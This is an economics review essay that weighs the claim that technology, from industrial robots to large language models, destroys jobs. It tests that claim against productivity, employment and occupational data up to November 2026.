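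Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the size of these hidden investments. If a company buys computers and its market value rises by more than the computers cost, they attribute the difference to procedures, training and other assets that don't appear in its accounts. The method is ingenious but risky, because share prices also rise when investors are too optimistic or when a company gains a monopoly.

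Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own results suggest that the J-curve explains little of the slowdown. Their corrected total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which adds about 0.3 points a year to growth over those 13 years. Byrne and colleagues put the slowdown in total factor productivity growth at about 1.25 points. The correction would explain about a quarter of the slowdown if it left growth before 2004 unchanged. But the 11.3% must have built up earlier, so the correction also raises growth before 2004 and explains less than a quarter of the slowdown, if any.

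The argument about slow reorganisation is more convincing and has some historical support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the computer age with the spread of electricity and the petrol engine between 1890 and 1940. In both cases, about 25 years of slow productivity growth came before a decade of fast growth (1915–1924 and 1995–2004), and then growth slowed again. In the earlier period it later recovered, to 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the first slowdown lasted eight years while the second lasted about fifteen.

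This reply supports Brynjolfsson and McAfee's optimism about technology but weakens their explanation of why jobs were scarce in 2011. If firms had not yet learned to use the new machines, the machines had not yet replaced many people. Reorganisation can even require more labour at first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which need engineers and factory workers for years before they displace many drivers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee can still blame older software, which firms had installed in the 1990s and had learned to use by 2004, but that explanation suits the jobless recovery after 2001 much better than the one after 2009.

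### The record up to 2026

Productivity growth has picked up since the pandemic. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, a figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised from 2.1% on December 8. Software is also growing faster than in the 2010s, though not as fast as in the 1990s.

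Growth has only recovered to its ordinary rate, since the average from 1947 onward is 2.2%. It is hard to say whether the recovery will last. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth and estimates the probability that the economy is now in a high one. At the end of 2025 the probability was 57% based on output per hour but only 21% based on total factor productivity. So far, workers seem to be producing more mainly because they have more equipment and software. The model's estimate is also uncertain when it uses only data up to 1997, although a boom had begun by then.

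If growth in output per hour falls back to the 1% of the 2010s, it will be very hard to argue that machines are putting people out of work at an increasing rate, however impressive they look. If it stays above 3% for several years, Brynjolfsson and McAfee will have been right that technology was speeding up, though it will have happened later than they expected. Their conclusion about jobs would need more evidence, because output per hour grew fast both in the late 1990s, when jobs were plentiful, and in the early 2000s, when they were scarce.

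## Do labour-saving machines reduce total employment?

Miller and Atkinson's 2013 report makes the optimists' case against *Race Against the Machine* at length. They think faster productivity growth would have helped American workers, not put them out of a job. In their view, people who blame machines for unemployment commit the **lump of labour fallacy**, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, so that people lose whatever work machines take over. The report is more convincing about where displaced workers find new jobs than about how soon they find them.

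### Where the savings go

Firms buy labour-saving machines to save money, and Miller and Atkinson point out that the savings go to customers as lower prices, to the remaining workers as higher pay or to shareholders as profit. Whoever gets the money spends it on things that other people have to make. In their example, competition forces insurers to pass their savings on to policyholders, who spend the money on dinners and books, so restaurants and bookshops hire more staff.

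Whether the insurers themselves end up with fewer staff depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose insurers sell a million policies a year at $100 each. They employ 1,000 clerks at $100,000 each and have no other expenses. Free software then lets each clerk handle 25% more policies, and competition cuts the price to $80. Other industries also employ one person for every $100,000 of sales.

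| | Weak response to the lower price | Moderate response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies sold | 1.05 million | 1.25 million | 1.4 million |
| Clerks employed | 840 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| Spending on insurance | $84 million | $100 million | $112 million |
| Change in jobs elsewhere | +160 | 0 | −120 |
| Total jobs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The elasticity changes where people work but not how many work. We can therefore learn little about total employment by counting the clerks a machine replaced, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee often did. But the total stays at 1,000 only because customers spend everything they save and because a dollar spent elsewhere employs as many people as a dollar spent on insurance.

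If people save the money instead, Miller and Atkinson expect lower interest rates to lead to its investment, "assuming that the economy is not in recession". That exception covers much of the period Brynjolfsson and McAfee were trying to explain. If the policyholders in the first column put their $16 million in the bank and nobody borrows it, the 160 clerks find no work and total employment falls to 840. The two sides disagree more about whether such job losses could continue after the recession ends.

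### The historical record and McAfee's reply

Miller and Atkinson also cite historical figures from the McKinsey Global Institute, in which employment fell while productivity rose in 8% of five-year periods and only 1% of ten-year periods between 1929 and 2009. This is reassuring, but the 71 ten-year periods overlap and cover only eight separate decades. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also claimed that the old relationship between productivity and employment had recently broken down, which an eighty-year average can't refute.

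Some of the research in Miller and Atkinson's survey is consistent with a temporary fall in employment. The economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball found that hours worked fall immediately after technology improves but soon return to normal. The jobless recovery after 2001 fits this pattern fairly well.

Miller and Atkinson's other explanation is demographic. They argue that population and culture, not productivity, determine the size of the workforce, and that job growth slowed in the 2000s largely because women's thirty-year move into paid work had peaked. This explains why the share of Americans with jobs stopped rising, but not why it fell. The Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017) reports that the employment-to-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54 fell by 3.3 percentage points between its peak in the late-1990s boom and its low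 after the 2001 recession. Retirement can't explain much of that drop either, because few people in this age group have retired.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *ITIF Debate* (2013) summarises a September 2013 debate between McAfee and Atkinson. McAfee agreed with much of the optimists' case, saying "Unambiguously, technology grows the overall pie," but he repeated the book's three divisions between winners and losers. He blamed technology for only part of the gap between output and jobs, also citing globalisation, outsourcing and changes in tax policy. Atkinson answered that productivity and employment can grow quickly together, and that the country had lost its jobs to foreign competition in manufacturing.

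McAfee's reply is a good answer to the view that growth must benefit all workers, but it does not explain missing jobs without the book's further argument that the winners save their gains.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists have become less confident that the future will resemble the past. In a 2017 poll that Autor cites, 35% to 40% of leading American economists thought that robots and artificial intelligence were likely to raise long-term unemployment substantially. In a 2018 brief for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo tried to work out when that might happen. They first asked why, if automation reduces workers' share of income, that share had stayed roughly stable through two centuries of automation while demand for labour grew.

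Their answer starts from an assumption that Miller and Atkinson leave out. In the insurance example, $100,000 of sales employs one person both before and after the software arrives. In reality, part of the money that used to pay clerks would go to the owners of the software, so each dollar of output would pay for less labour. For the whole economy:

total wages = output × labour's share of output

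The number of jobs equals total wages divided by average pay, and total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it. Automation changes both output and labour's share. The **displacement effect** lowers labour's share because machines take over tasks that people used to do. The **productivity effect** raises output because cheaper production leaves people with more to spend, which increases demand for the tasks that still need workers. Employers want more labour only if output grows enough to outweigh the fall in labour's share.

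Suppose output is $1,000 billion and workers receive 60% of it. Automation then cuts their share to 57%.

| | Output ($ billion) | Labour's share | Total wages ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Machines that save a lot of money | 1,100 | 57% | 627 |
| Machines that save little | 1,020 | 57% | 581 |
| Machines that save little, plus new tasks for people | 1,020 | 59% | 602 |

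Output must grow by about 5.3% to keep total wages at $600 billion. If it grows by only 2%, employers can afford about 3% fewer workers at the old rate of pay. Either some people lose their jobs or everyone accepts lower wages. A bit of both is likely, since some people stop working when pay falls.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, give the conditions more exactly. For each task that a robot could do, they calculate:

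saving = 1 − (cost of the task with a robot ÷ cost with a worker)

If a worker welds a car door for $10 and a robot does it for $7, the saving is 30%, the figure they assume for industrial robots. If the robot does it for $9.90, the saving is only 1%, but the welder still loses the work. So employment falls when savings are small and can rise when savings are large. Their model also includes a smaller negative effect on employment, because people who become richer may choose to work less.

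This makes mediocre machines a greater danger to workers than brilliant ones, which is awkward for *Race Against the Machine* because it warned about how impressive computers had become. Mediocre machines also don't reconcile the book's argument with the slow productivity growth after 2004, because even they would have raised output per hour if the workers they displaced had found no other jobs.

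Some new machines displace no workers. When a faster welding robot replaces an old one, for example, it takes over work that a robot was already doing. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts that such improvements always raise employment and wages, because they have a productivity effect but no displacement effect.

The table's last row shows the creation of new tasks in which people are better than machines, the effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo use to solve their puzzle. Engineering, repair, clerical and financial work grew while British inventors were mechanising textiles. Factories and offices expanded when machines took over farm work. Acemoglu and Restrepo think people need not share the fate of Leontief's horses because people, unlike horses, can take up new and more complex tasks.

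They also point to newer work such as programming, data administration and meeting planning. They link about 60% of the roughly 50 million US jobs added between 1980 and 2015 to faster growth in occupations with many new job titles. This evidence is suggestive, but an occupation may gain titles because it is growing, and an employer can change a title without changing the work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo describe a force that keeps automation and new tasks for people roughly in balance. Automation raises output per worker more than it raises wages, which makes labour cheap relative to what it produces. Inventors then have more reason to create tasks for people and less reason to develop machines that replace them. Employment can return to its old level after a chance run of labour-saving inventions. But if labour-saving machines have become permanently easier to invent, the economy settles at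 a lower share of income for workers and perhaps fewer jobs. If machines become cheap enough relative to wages, they take over every task.

Firms may also automate more than is good for the country. Suppose a worker costs a firm $20 an hour, a machine does the same work for $16, and the worker's time is worth $12 an hour in its best other use. The firm saves $4 an hour by buying the machine, but the country spends $16 on machinery to free an hour worth only $12, so it is $4 poorer.

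In this framework the optimists' result is possible but not guaranteed. The framework also helps explain Brynjolfsson and McAfee's point about institutions, since Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that new tasks may fail to raise demand for labour if schools don't teach people how to do them. Whether automation outpaced new tasks in the 2000s is an empirical question.

### Robots in American towns

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the displacement effect using data on industrial robots, reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble and pack without an operator. Firms in the United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers had 38% of the robots and electronics firms 15%.

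Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the same 722 commuting zones as the research on Chinese imports. To measure each zone's exposure to robots, they multiplied each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots the industry had added per thousand workers, with a small adjustment for growth in its output, and added up the results. For example, if carmakers employ a tenth of a zone's workers and have added 40 robots per thousand workers, while metal firms employ a twentieth and have added ten, the zone's exposure is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 robots per thousand workers.

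As in the study of Chinese imports, they counted only the part of the American increase in robots that matched trends abroad, in this case Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. This excludes purely American reasons for buying robots, such as a union winning higher pay. They used each town's mix of industries in 1970, before robots became common.

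Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced a town's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, compared with other towns. That is about six jobs per robot. Many of the jobs lost were those of machinists, assemblers and welders, but builders, shops and personal services also cut staff as their customers lost income. About three-quarters of the fall in employment came from people leaving the labour force, and more people in these towns drew disability and retirement benefits. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had predicted something like this for less skilled workers.

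Some of Acemoglu and Restrepo's checks are persuasive. Towns that later received many robots had not been doing unusually badly between 1970 and 1990, and the estimate hardly changed when they allowed for Chinese imports and the decline of routine jobs. A weakness is that the car industry's share of local jobs accounts for two-thirds of the difference in exposure to robots between towns, so anything else that hurt car towns could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar effect for robots in other industries, though less precisely measured.

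### From towns to the whole country

Multiplying six jobs by the 120,000 robots added during the period gives a loss of about 750,000 jobs. But this study, like the one on Chinese imports, measures only how much worse one town did than another, and the same gap can occur with different national losses. Suppose a car town does worse than an office town of equal size by six jobs for every robot. The car town may have lost six jobs while the office town stayed the same, in which case the country lost six. Or the car town may have lost three while the office town gained three, because people there bought cheaper cars and spent the savings locally, in which case the country lost none. Or the car town may have lost seven and the office town one, in which case the country lost eight.

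Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore built a model of towns that trade with one another, so that customers everywhere benefit from cheaper goods and shareholders everywhere share the profits. They could not estimate several of the model's quantities from the towns, so they assumed values for them, for example that one robot does the work of three people. In the model, each extra robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot.

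At that rate, 120,000 robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs over 14 years. That is a serious loss for the affected towns, but it is about 2% of the 18 million jobs that Brynjolfsson and McAfee counted as missing. Acemoglu and Restrepo themselves estimate that Chinese imports reduced local employment about two and a half times as much as robots did.

Even the 400,000 figure is uncertain. The Economic Policy Institute accepted the local estimates but objected that the national model assumes full employment at the start and end of the period, and so leaves out changes in total spending. This omission could bias the result in either direction. The Institute's economists acknowledge that robots might eliminate more jobs than the model implies if they shift income to rich people, who save more of it. The national figure also depends heavily on the model's details. In their 2017 working paper, Acemoglu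 and Restrepo gave a range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and preferred the upper figure, but in the published version they preferred 0.2.

The Institute also argued that robots could not explain why the 2000s were worse than the 1990s, because they spread at the same pace in both decades. But the published figures show that they spread faster in the 2000s. American firms had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s, 0.7 in 2000 and 1.4 in the late 2000s. The timing therefore fits Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument, but there were too few robots to matter much nationally.

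### Counting the gains elsewhere

Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, tried to measure both the jobs that automation creates and those it destroys, using regions in 27 European countries from 1999 to 2010. They studied technology that replaces routine work, a broader category than robots, and estimated three effects: firms replace workers with machines, their lower prices bring in more orders, and the extra income supports jobs in local shops and services.

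Gregory and colleagues found that machines replaced many workers, but extra demand more than made up for this, so total demand for labour rose. The version of their paper published in 2022 focused on trade between regions, which a simple comparison of towns leaves out. Their result is good evidence that strong displacement and rising employment can occur together. But the size of the gain depends on where the profits from the technology end up. If the owners of the machines save their profits or spend them outside the region, those profits create fewer local jobs. Brynjolfsson and McAfee have a similar worry about who receives the gains.

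Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, studied 28 industries in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity, which captures every kind of innovation. A boom can raise both an industry's productivity and its employment, so they used the industry's average productivity growth in other countries instead.

Industries with faster productivity growth tended to lose jobs relative to the rest, but total employment grew in all 19 countries Autor and Salomons studied. They traced the gains to other industries and to the economy as a whole, and they warn against concluding from the relative losses alone that productivity growth reduces total employment.

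| Where productivity growth affected jobs | Effect on total employment (approximate % a year) |
|---|---|
| In the industry that became more productive | −0.22 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 |
| In industries that sell to it | +0.05 |
| Throughout the economy, as incomes rose | +0.30 |
| Total | +0.48 |

Cheaper telephone calls, for example, help banks, travel firms and many other businesses that use telephones to expand and hire. Over the 37 years, the more productive industries lost jobs equal to about 8% of total employment, but the net effect was a gain of almost a fifth.

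The 0.30 for rising incomes is the least reliable part. Autor and Salomons estimated it from the tendency of employment to grow when national output grows, but output also grows because more people are working. Without it, the other effects still add up to a gain of about 0.18% a year. The study is the best evidence for Miller and Atkinson's claim that savings create jobs elsewhere, and it covers four decades and many countries.

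Labour's share of income fell in industries with fast productivity growth, and gains elsewhere did not make up for this, so workers had more jobs but a smaller share of what they produced. McAfee's position looks stronger than Atkinson's on this point. However, Autor and Salomons could not explain why labour's share fell faster in the 2000s. Their data also end in 2007, and an average over four decades can hide a weaker response in the final one.

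### Why robots and computers give different results

The robot study reports job losses while the two broader studies report gains, partly because they measure different things. Industrial robots mostly take over tasks that people were doing. Total factor productivity also rises when a firm invents a better drug, organises its warehouse more sensibly or makes an existing machine faster, and none of these has to displace anyone. Autor and Salomons acknowledge that their method can't separate automation from other innovation, so particular machines could still have reduced employment despite the average gain.

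The results also depend on what is compared. Autor and Salomons describe a study by Graetz and Michaels that used the same robot data but compared industries in different countries instead of American towns. It found that robots raised productivity and wages and had no measurable effect on total hours worked. American towns may have suffered more, or the car industry may explain some of the difference. Neither comparison directly measures national employment.

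Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote mainly about software, so computers are more relevant to their argument. Acemoglu and Restrepo also measured each town's exposure to investment in information technology. Employment did no worse in towns where industries had invested more in computers, which fits the result of *Untangling Trade and Technology*. Pay in those towns grew somewhat faster.

The Economic Policy Institute concluded from this that automation as a whole had been good for working-class Americans, since firms spend far more on other equipment than on robots. That goes too far, because spending on information technology does not measure automation. A firm that buys a payroll program may dismiss a clerk, and a firm that buys a design program may hire another engineer, but both purchases count as the same kind of investment. An average effect near zero may mean that computers rarely eliminate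 jobs, or that large losses among clerks offset large gains among engineers.

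## What happened to employment after 2011

*Race Against the Machine* warned that the disruption of 2011 would grow as computers improved. Computers did improve, but over the next eight years the unemployment rate fell from 8.8% to 3.5%, the lowest in half a century.

### The recovery

The employment-to-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54 is a better test than the unemployment rate, which falls when people give up looking for work. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly data, about 80% of this group had a job in early 2007 and about 75% in October 2011. By February 2020 the figure was 80.5%, slightly higher than before the recession.

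By 2019 unemployment had fallen almost a percentage point below its 2007 level, although nobody had retrained millions of clerks and machine operators and software had become much better. If the unemployment of 2011 had been mainly structural, it should have stopped falling well above the 2007 level, even after spending recovered. Sahin and colleagues had attributed at most a third of the rise in unemployment to mismatch, and that part disappeared too. This is strong evidence that most of the slump came from weak demand, and it refutes the claim of irreversible change in the book's subtitle, at least for the number of jobs.

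A defender of the book can reasonably reply that technology may have slowed the recovery without preventing it. Payrolls took more than six years to regain their old peak, a long stretch of a working life. Eight years also gave people time to retrain, move or retire, so the recovery could reflect institutions catching up. And productivity grew unusually slowly in the 2010s, so the decade is weak evidence of what happens when technology speeds up.

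The totals also don't show who did not return to work. The share of 25-to-54-year-olds with a job was 81.9% in April 2000 and did not reach that level again in the next 25 years. Among men of that age, it fell from about 89% in 2000 to about 86% in 2019, while among women it had roughly returned to its old peak. These figures don't reflect pay or type of work, so a bookkeeper who lost her job in 2009 and found one in a café in 2013 counts the same as before, even if she earns half as much.

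### From the pandemic to November 2026

The 2020 recession was much deeper and shorter than the previous one. Unemployment jumped from 3.5% in February to 14.8% in April. The share of adults with a job fell from 61.2% to 51.3% in the same two months, according to YCharts' *US Employment-population Ratio*, but was back to 57.4% by October. Payrolls regained their old peak by mid-2022, in less than two and a half years. The two recessions are not directly comparable, because most people laid off in April 2020 expected their employers to call them back, and the government replaced lost income on a far larger scale than in 2009. Still, employment recovered quickly even though software was better than ever, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that modern technology makes recoveries jobless.

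Unemployment then stayed below 4.0% for 27 months, the longest such run since the late 1960s, according to Advisor Perspectives' *U.S. Workforce Recovery Analysis*. It climbed to 4.6% in November 2025. Employment was still high among people in mid-career. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that 80.7% of those aged 25 to 54 had a job in December 2025, while younger workers were struggling to find one.

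In November 2026, the latest month reported, employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month, bringing its decline over the year to a million. Hourly pay rose by 3% while prices rose by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy less than a year earlier.

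Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because an economy at full employment has few people left to hire. A pessimist could answer that Brynjolfsson and McAfee predicted that displaced workers would leave the labour force. One month's figures cannot settle this, since a monthly change in payrolls has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' report for October, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

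Employment data since 2011 give little support to the pessimistic argument. In October 2026 about 28% of the unemployed had been looking for work for more than six months, compared with about 42% at the end of 2011. Six million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job. Employers had added only 48,000 jobs a month over the previous year, but a labour force that isn't growing needs few new jobs.

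The share of adults with a job was 59.3% that October, barely a point above its 2011 level. The small rise mostly reflects an ageing population rather than a failed recovery. For example, if 80% of people aged 25 to 54 work and 30% of other adults do, the overall share is 60% when 60 adults in 100 are aged 25 to 54. If ageing reduces that group to 50 in 100, the share falls to 55%, although people of any given age are just as likely to work as before.

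### How fast occupations changed

The number of jobs can recover while their mix keeps changing, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee believed the mix was changing unusually fast. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) checked this in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, using censuses and surveys going back to 1880. They measured "churn", which is how much occupations' shares of all jobs changed from one period to the next.

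The mix of American jobs changed less from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period on record. Farming employed more than 40% of workers in 1880 and lost about four percentage points a decade until it employed 3% in 1970. Blue-collar work then shrank at the same pace, from about 40% of jobs in 1960 to 20% in 2010. The mix changed faster from 1940 to 1970, when farm work was still disappearing and office work was expanding quickly, than at any time in the computer age. David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the 2000s and 2010s were a time of "automation anxiety", although by his measure disruption had already slowed by 1990.

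*Race Against the Machine* argued that technology had outrun people's ability to adapt, but earlier generations adapted to larger changes, which weakens that explanation. However, Deming and colleagues' measure covers only the jobs that people hold, so a machinist who goes on disability benefits drops out of it. It also misses changes inside an occupation, such as a secretary who stops typing letters and starts organising conferences.

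Deming and colleagues also found that the pattern of change had shifted since about 2010:

- Jobs no longer polarised. Low-paid and middle-paid occupations both lost share, while highly paid managerial, professional and technical work grew quickly.
- Low-paid service work, such as cleaning and food preparation, stopped gaining share after growing rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s.
- Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.
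- The country had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although the economy as a whole had added more than 19 million jobs.

The retail figure partly supports Brynjolfsson and McAfee, who had identified shop assistants as early victims. Their statistics ended in 2002 and showed little more than ordinary productivity growth, but a decade later shop assistants did lose jobs, and output per worker grew faster in retailing than elsewhere. Online shopping also created work for delivery drivers and people who pick and pack orders. Office work fits the book's argument more closely. Since 1990, the share of American jobs held by secretaries, billing clerks and similar staff has fallen by more than half.

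The end of polarisation is better news for the average worker than for the displaced one. The growing share of well-paid jobs means that the economy was not replacing good jobs with bad ones in the 2010s, but displaced workers, such as former shop assistants, did not necessarily move into well-paid jobs such as software development.

Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew showed in 2023 that low-paid workers' wages also rose after the pandemic, and grew much faster than those of high earners. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay had widened since 1980, and these gains reversed at least a quarter of that increase. Young people without degrees gained most, largely because they could move to better-paying employers. Deming and colleagues suggest that rising labour costs are also why service jobs stopped growing.

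In Autor's earlier account, displaced clerks moved into restaurant and care home jobs, and the added competition for work held down wages there. The software that had displaced them was still in use in 2021, but employers were short of staff and wages rose. For low-paid workers in these years, the balance between jobs and jobseekers mattered more than what computers could do.

### Driverless cars

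Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote in 2011 that the challenge of automating driving on populated roads had "largely been met". Fifteen years later, Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only in parts of some American cities. Engineers needed most of those years to turn a car that could usually drive itself into one that was safe without a human ready to take over.

The effect of driverless vehicles on employment has been smaller still. In 2019 Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson imagined them eliminating two million driving jobs in ten years. Yet the courier and messenger industry added 71,000 jobs between February and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. *Race Against the Machine* was right that machines would learn to drive, but it gave little sense of how long a profession can last after a machine is first shown to do its work.

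### Language models and the young

Progress with language came later but reached users much faster. A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next word from enormous amounts of text, and so can write, summarise, answer questions and program. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first such system to attract a mass audience, in November 2022. Earlier software had taken over work that followed explicit rules, but language models can also do parts of the work of lawyers, analysts and programmers, who were expected to benefit from computers under the task model of the 2000s.

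Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues have produced the best-known evidence on what followed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company. Its main sample follows the same employers from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers each month. These records are a great improvement on the national totals in *Race Against the Machine* because they show each worker's age and occupation.

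They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to language models, using scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Roughly:

exposure = (tasks a model alone could speed up + ½ × tasks it could speed up with extra software) ÷ all tasks

"Speed up" means at least halve the time a task takes. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a model could speed up four by itself and two more with extra software, the occupation's exposure is (4 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.5. The score measures what a model could do, whether or not employers use it that way.

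Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that there is no sign of widespread job losses from AI. The exception is workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, they would stand at 110 on a scale where November 2022 is 100, and they actually stand at 89:

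shortfall = 1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

Workers over 30 show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not dismiss more of them. Base pay hardly changed.

The 13% shortfall that made headlines in August 2025 came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The simpler method behind the 19% figure gives a shortfall of 15% in the 2025 data, so the 19% does not show a sudden deterioration from 13%.

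Two findings point towards AI as a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand whole tasks to the model from those in which they work with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but was flat or rising in the second. The declines were also larger in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which makes sense because language models learn from text. Experienced workers gained ground in occupations that depend on practice.

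Language models also weaken the case for the book's remedy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put much of their hope in more and better education, but formal education mostly teaches the kind of knowledge that these models have already absorbed.

The gap matters greatly to the workers affected but is too small to show up in national unemployment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in their employment in those groups amounts to about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, and growth in other occupations offset most of it.

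### Doubts about the 19%

The revised paper acknowledges that part of the later decline in exposed occupations reversed a boom during the pandemic, when people who could work from home kept their jobs. From its peak in mid-2020, the most exposed group lost about 30 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The first 13 points returned it to its pre-pandemic level, and the other 17, lost after November 2022, took it below that level.

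Jobs exposed to AI also tend to require degrees. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halves from 18% to 9%, and in a second sample it is too small to distinguish from zero. The smaller figure is more accurate if something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their studies. But if a high share of graduates mainly indicates work that language models can do, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

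The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients are representative of employers nationwide. They are larger than average, and young people may have found jobs in exposed occupations at small new firms instead. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their data for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey. The figures are young workers' employment growth in the most exposed occupations minus their employment growth in the least exposed.

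| Gap, in percentage points | ADP payrolls | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 | −2.2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The two sources give very similar results for offices, where one would expect language models to matter most, but different results for schools, hospitals and government. In 2024 the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey, which explains some of the difference. Until someone explains the rest, 19% is a reasonable figure for young office workers at larger firms but probably too high for the whole country.

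### Other tests in 2026

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked whether the pattern was new. They used public records of employment by industry to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. If exposed jobs fell by 10% relative to other jobs among the younger workers and by 2% among the older ones, the additional loss among the young would be about 8%. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected exposed jobs equally in both age groups.

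By this method, employment of young workers in exposed industries fell about 16% between 2022 and the end of 2025. But it had also fallen about 15% around the 2001 recession and about 18% around the 2007–2009 recession, long before large language models existed. When employers become cautious, they stop hiring first, which hurts beginners.

This weakens the case for AI as the cause but does not refute it, because there was no recession in 2022–2025. In the earlier episodes, exposed industries also cut older workers. This time, older workers' employment in those industries held up, while young workers' employment fell by about 13%. However, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and Meng and Chen could not rule them out as a cause. Their estimate from a household survey also shrank from about 12% to 2% when they changed how they combined the data.

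A sharper test is to compare firms that use AI with firms that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this for Denmark, where hiring and firing are about as easy as in the United States. They worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, programmers, journalists and office clerks. The late-2024 round reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours.

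Their method compares changes in employment at firms that encourage chatbots with changes at similar firms that don't. If junior staff fall from ten to eight at both, the estimated effect is zero, even though both lost junior jobs. They found something close to this in Denmark, where young people's employment in exposed occupations declined, but no faster at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Effects on pay and hours were also indistinguishable from zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%.

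Yet work had changed. In workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided company chatbots and offered training, 93% of workers had used the tools and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new tasks, such as checking the model's output. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers.

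Humlum and Vestergaard's study is the best evidence that something other than AI adoption was holding back young workers up to 2024. But a firm that has not adopted AI could still hire fewer beginners because it expects AI to do their work later. The study's records also end in December 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and could rarely carry out long pieces of work alone. Research on American firms is mixed. Meng and Chen cite one study in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors and another in which firms that adopted a programming assistant hired more entry-level engineers.

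In the most recent test, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) reasoned that if AI was closing off careers, unemployment among new graduates should have jumped in June, July and August 2026. It did not jump compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two points but did not change the conclusion.

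Fairlie and Wu's result and the Stanford one can both be true, because a graduate who hoped to be a programmer but works as a hotel manager lowers employment in the exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. Together, these studies make it fairly clear that young Americans are finding it harder to get into exposed office jobs. AI is a plausible part of the reason, more so in 2026 than in 2024, but nobody has yet shown how much it has contributed.

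### How Brynjolfsson changed his mind

In December 2012, Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that the great decoupling would not reverse. It did reverse for employment. In his later work, Brynjolfsson focuses less on how fast machines improve and more on what people build them to do.

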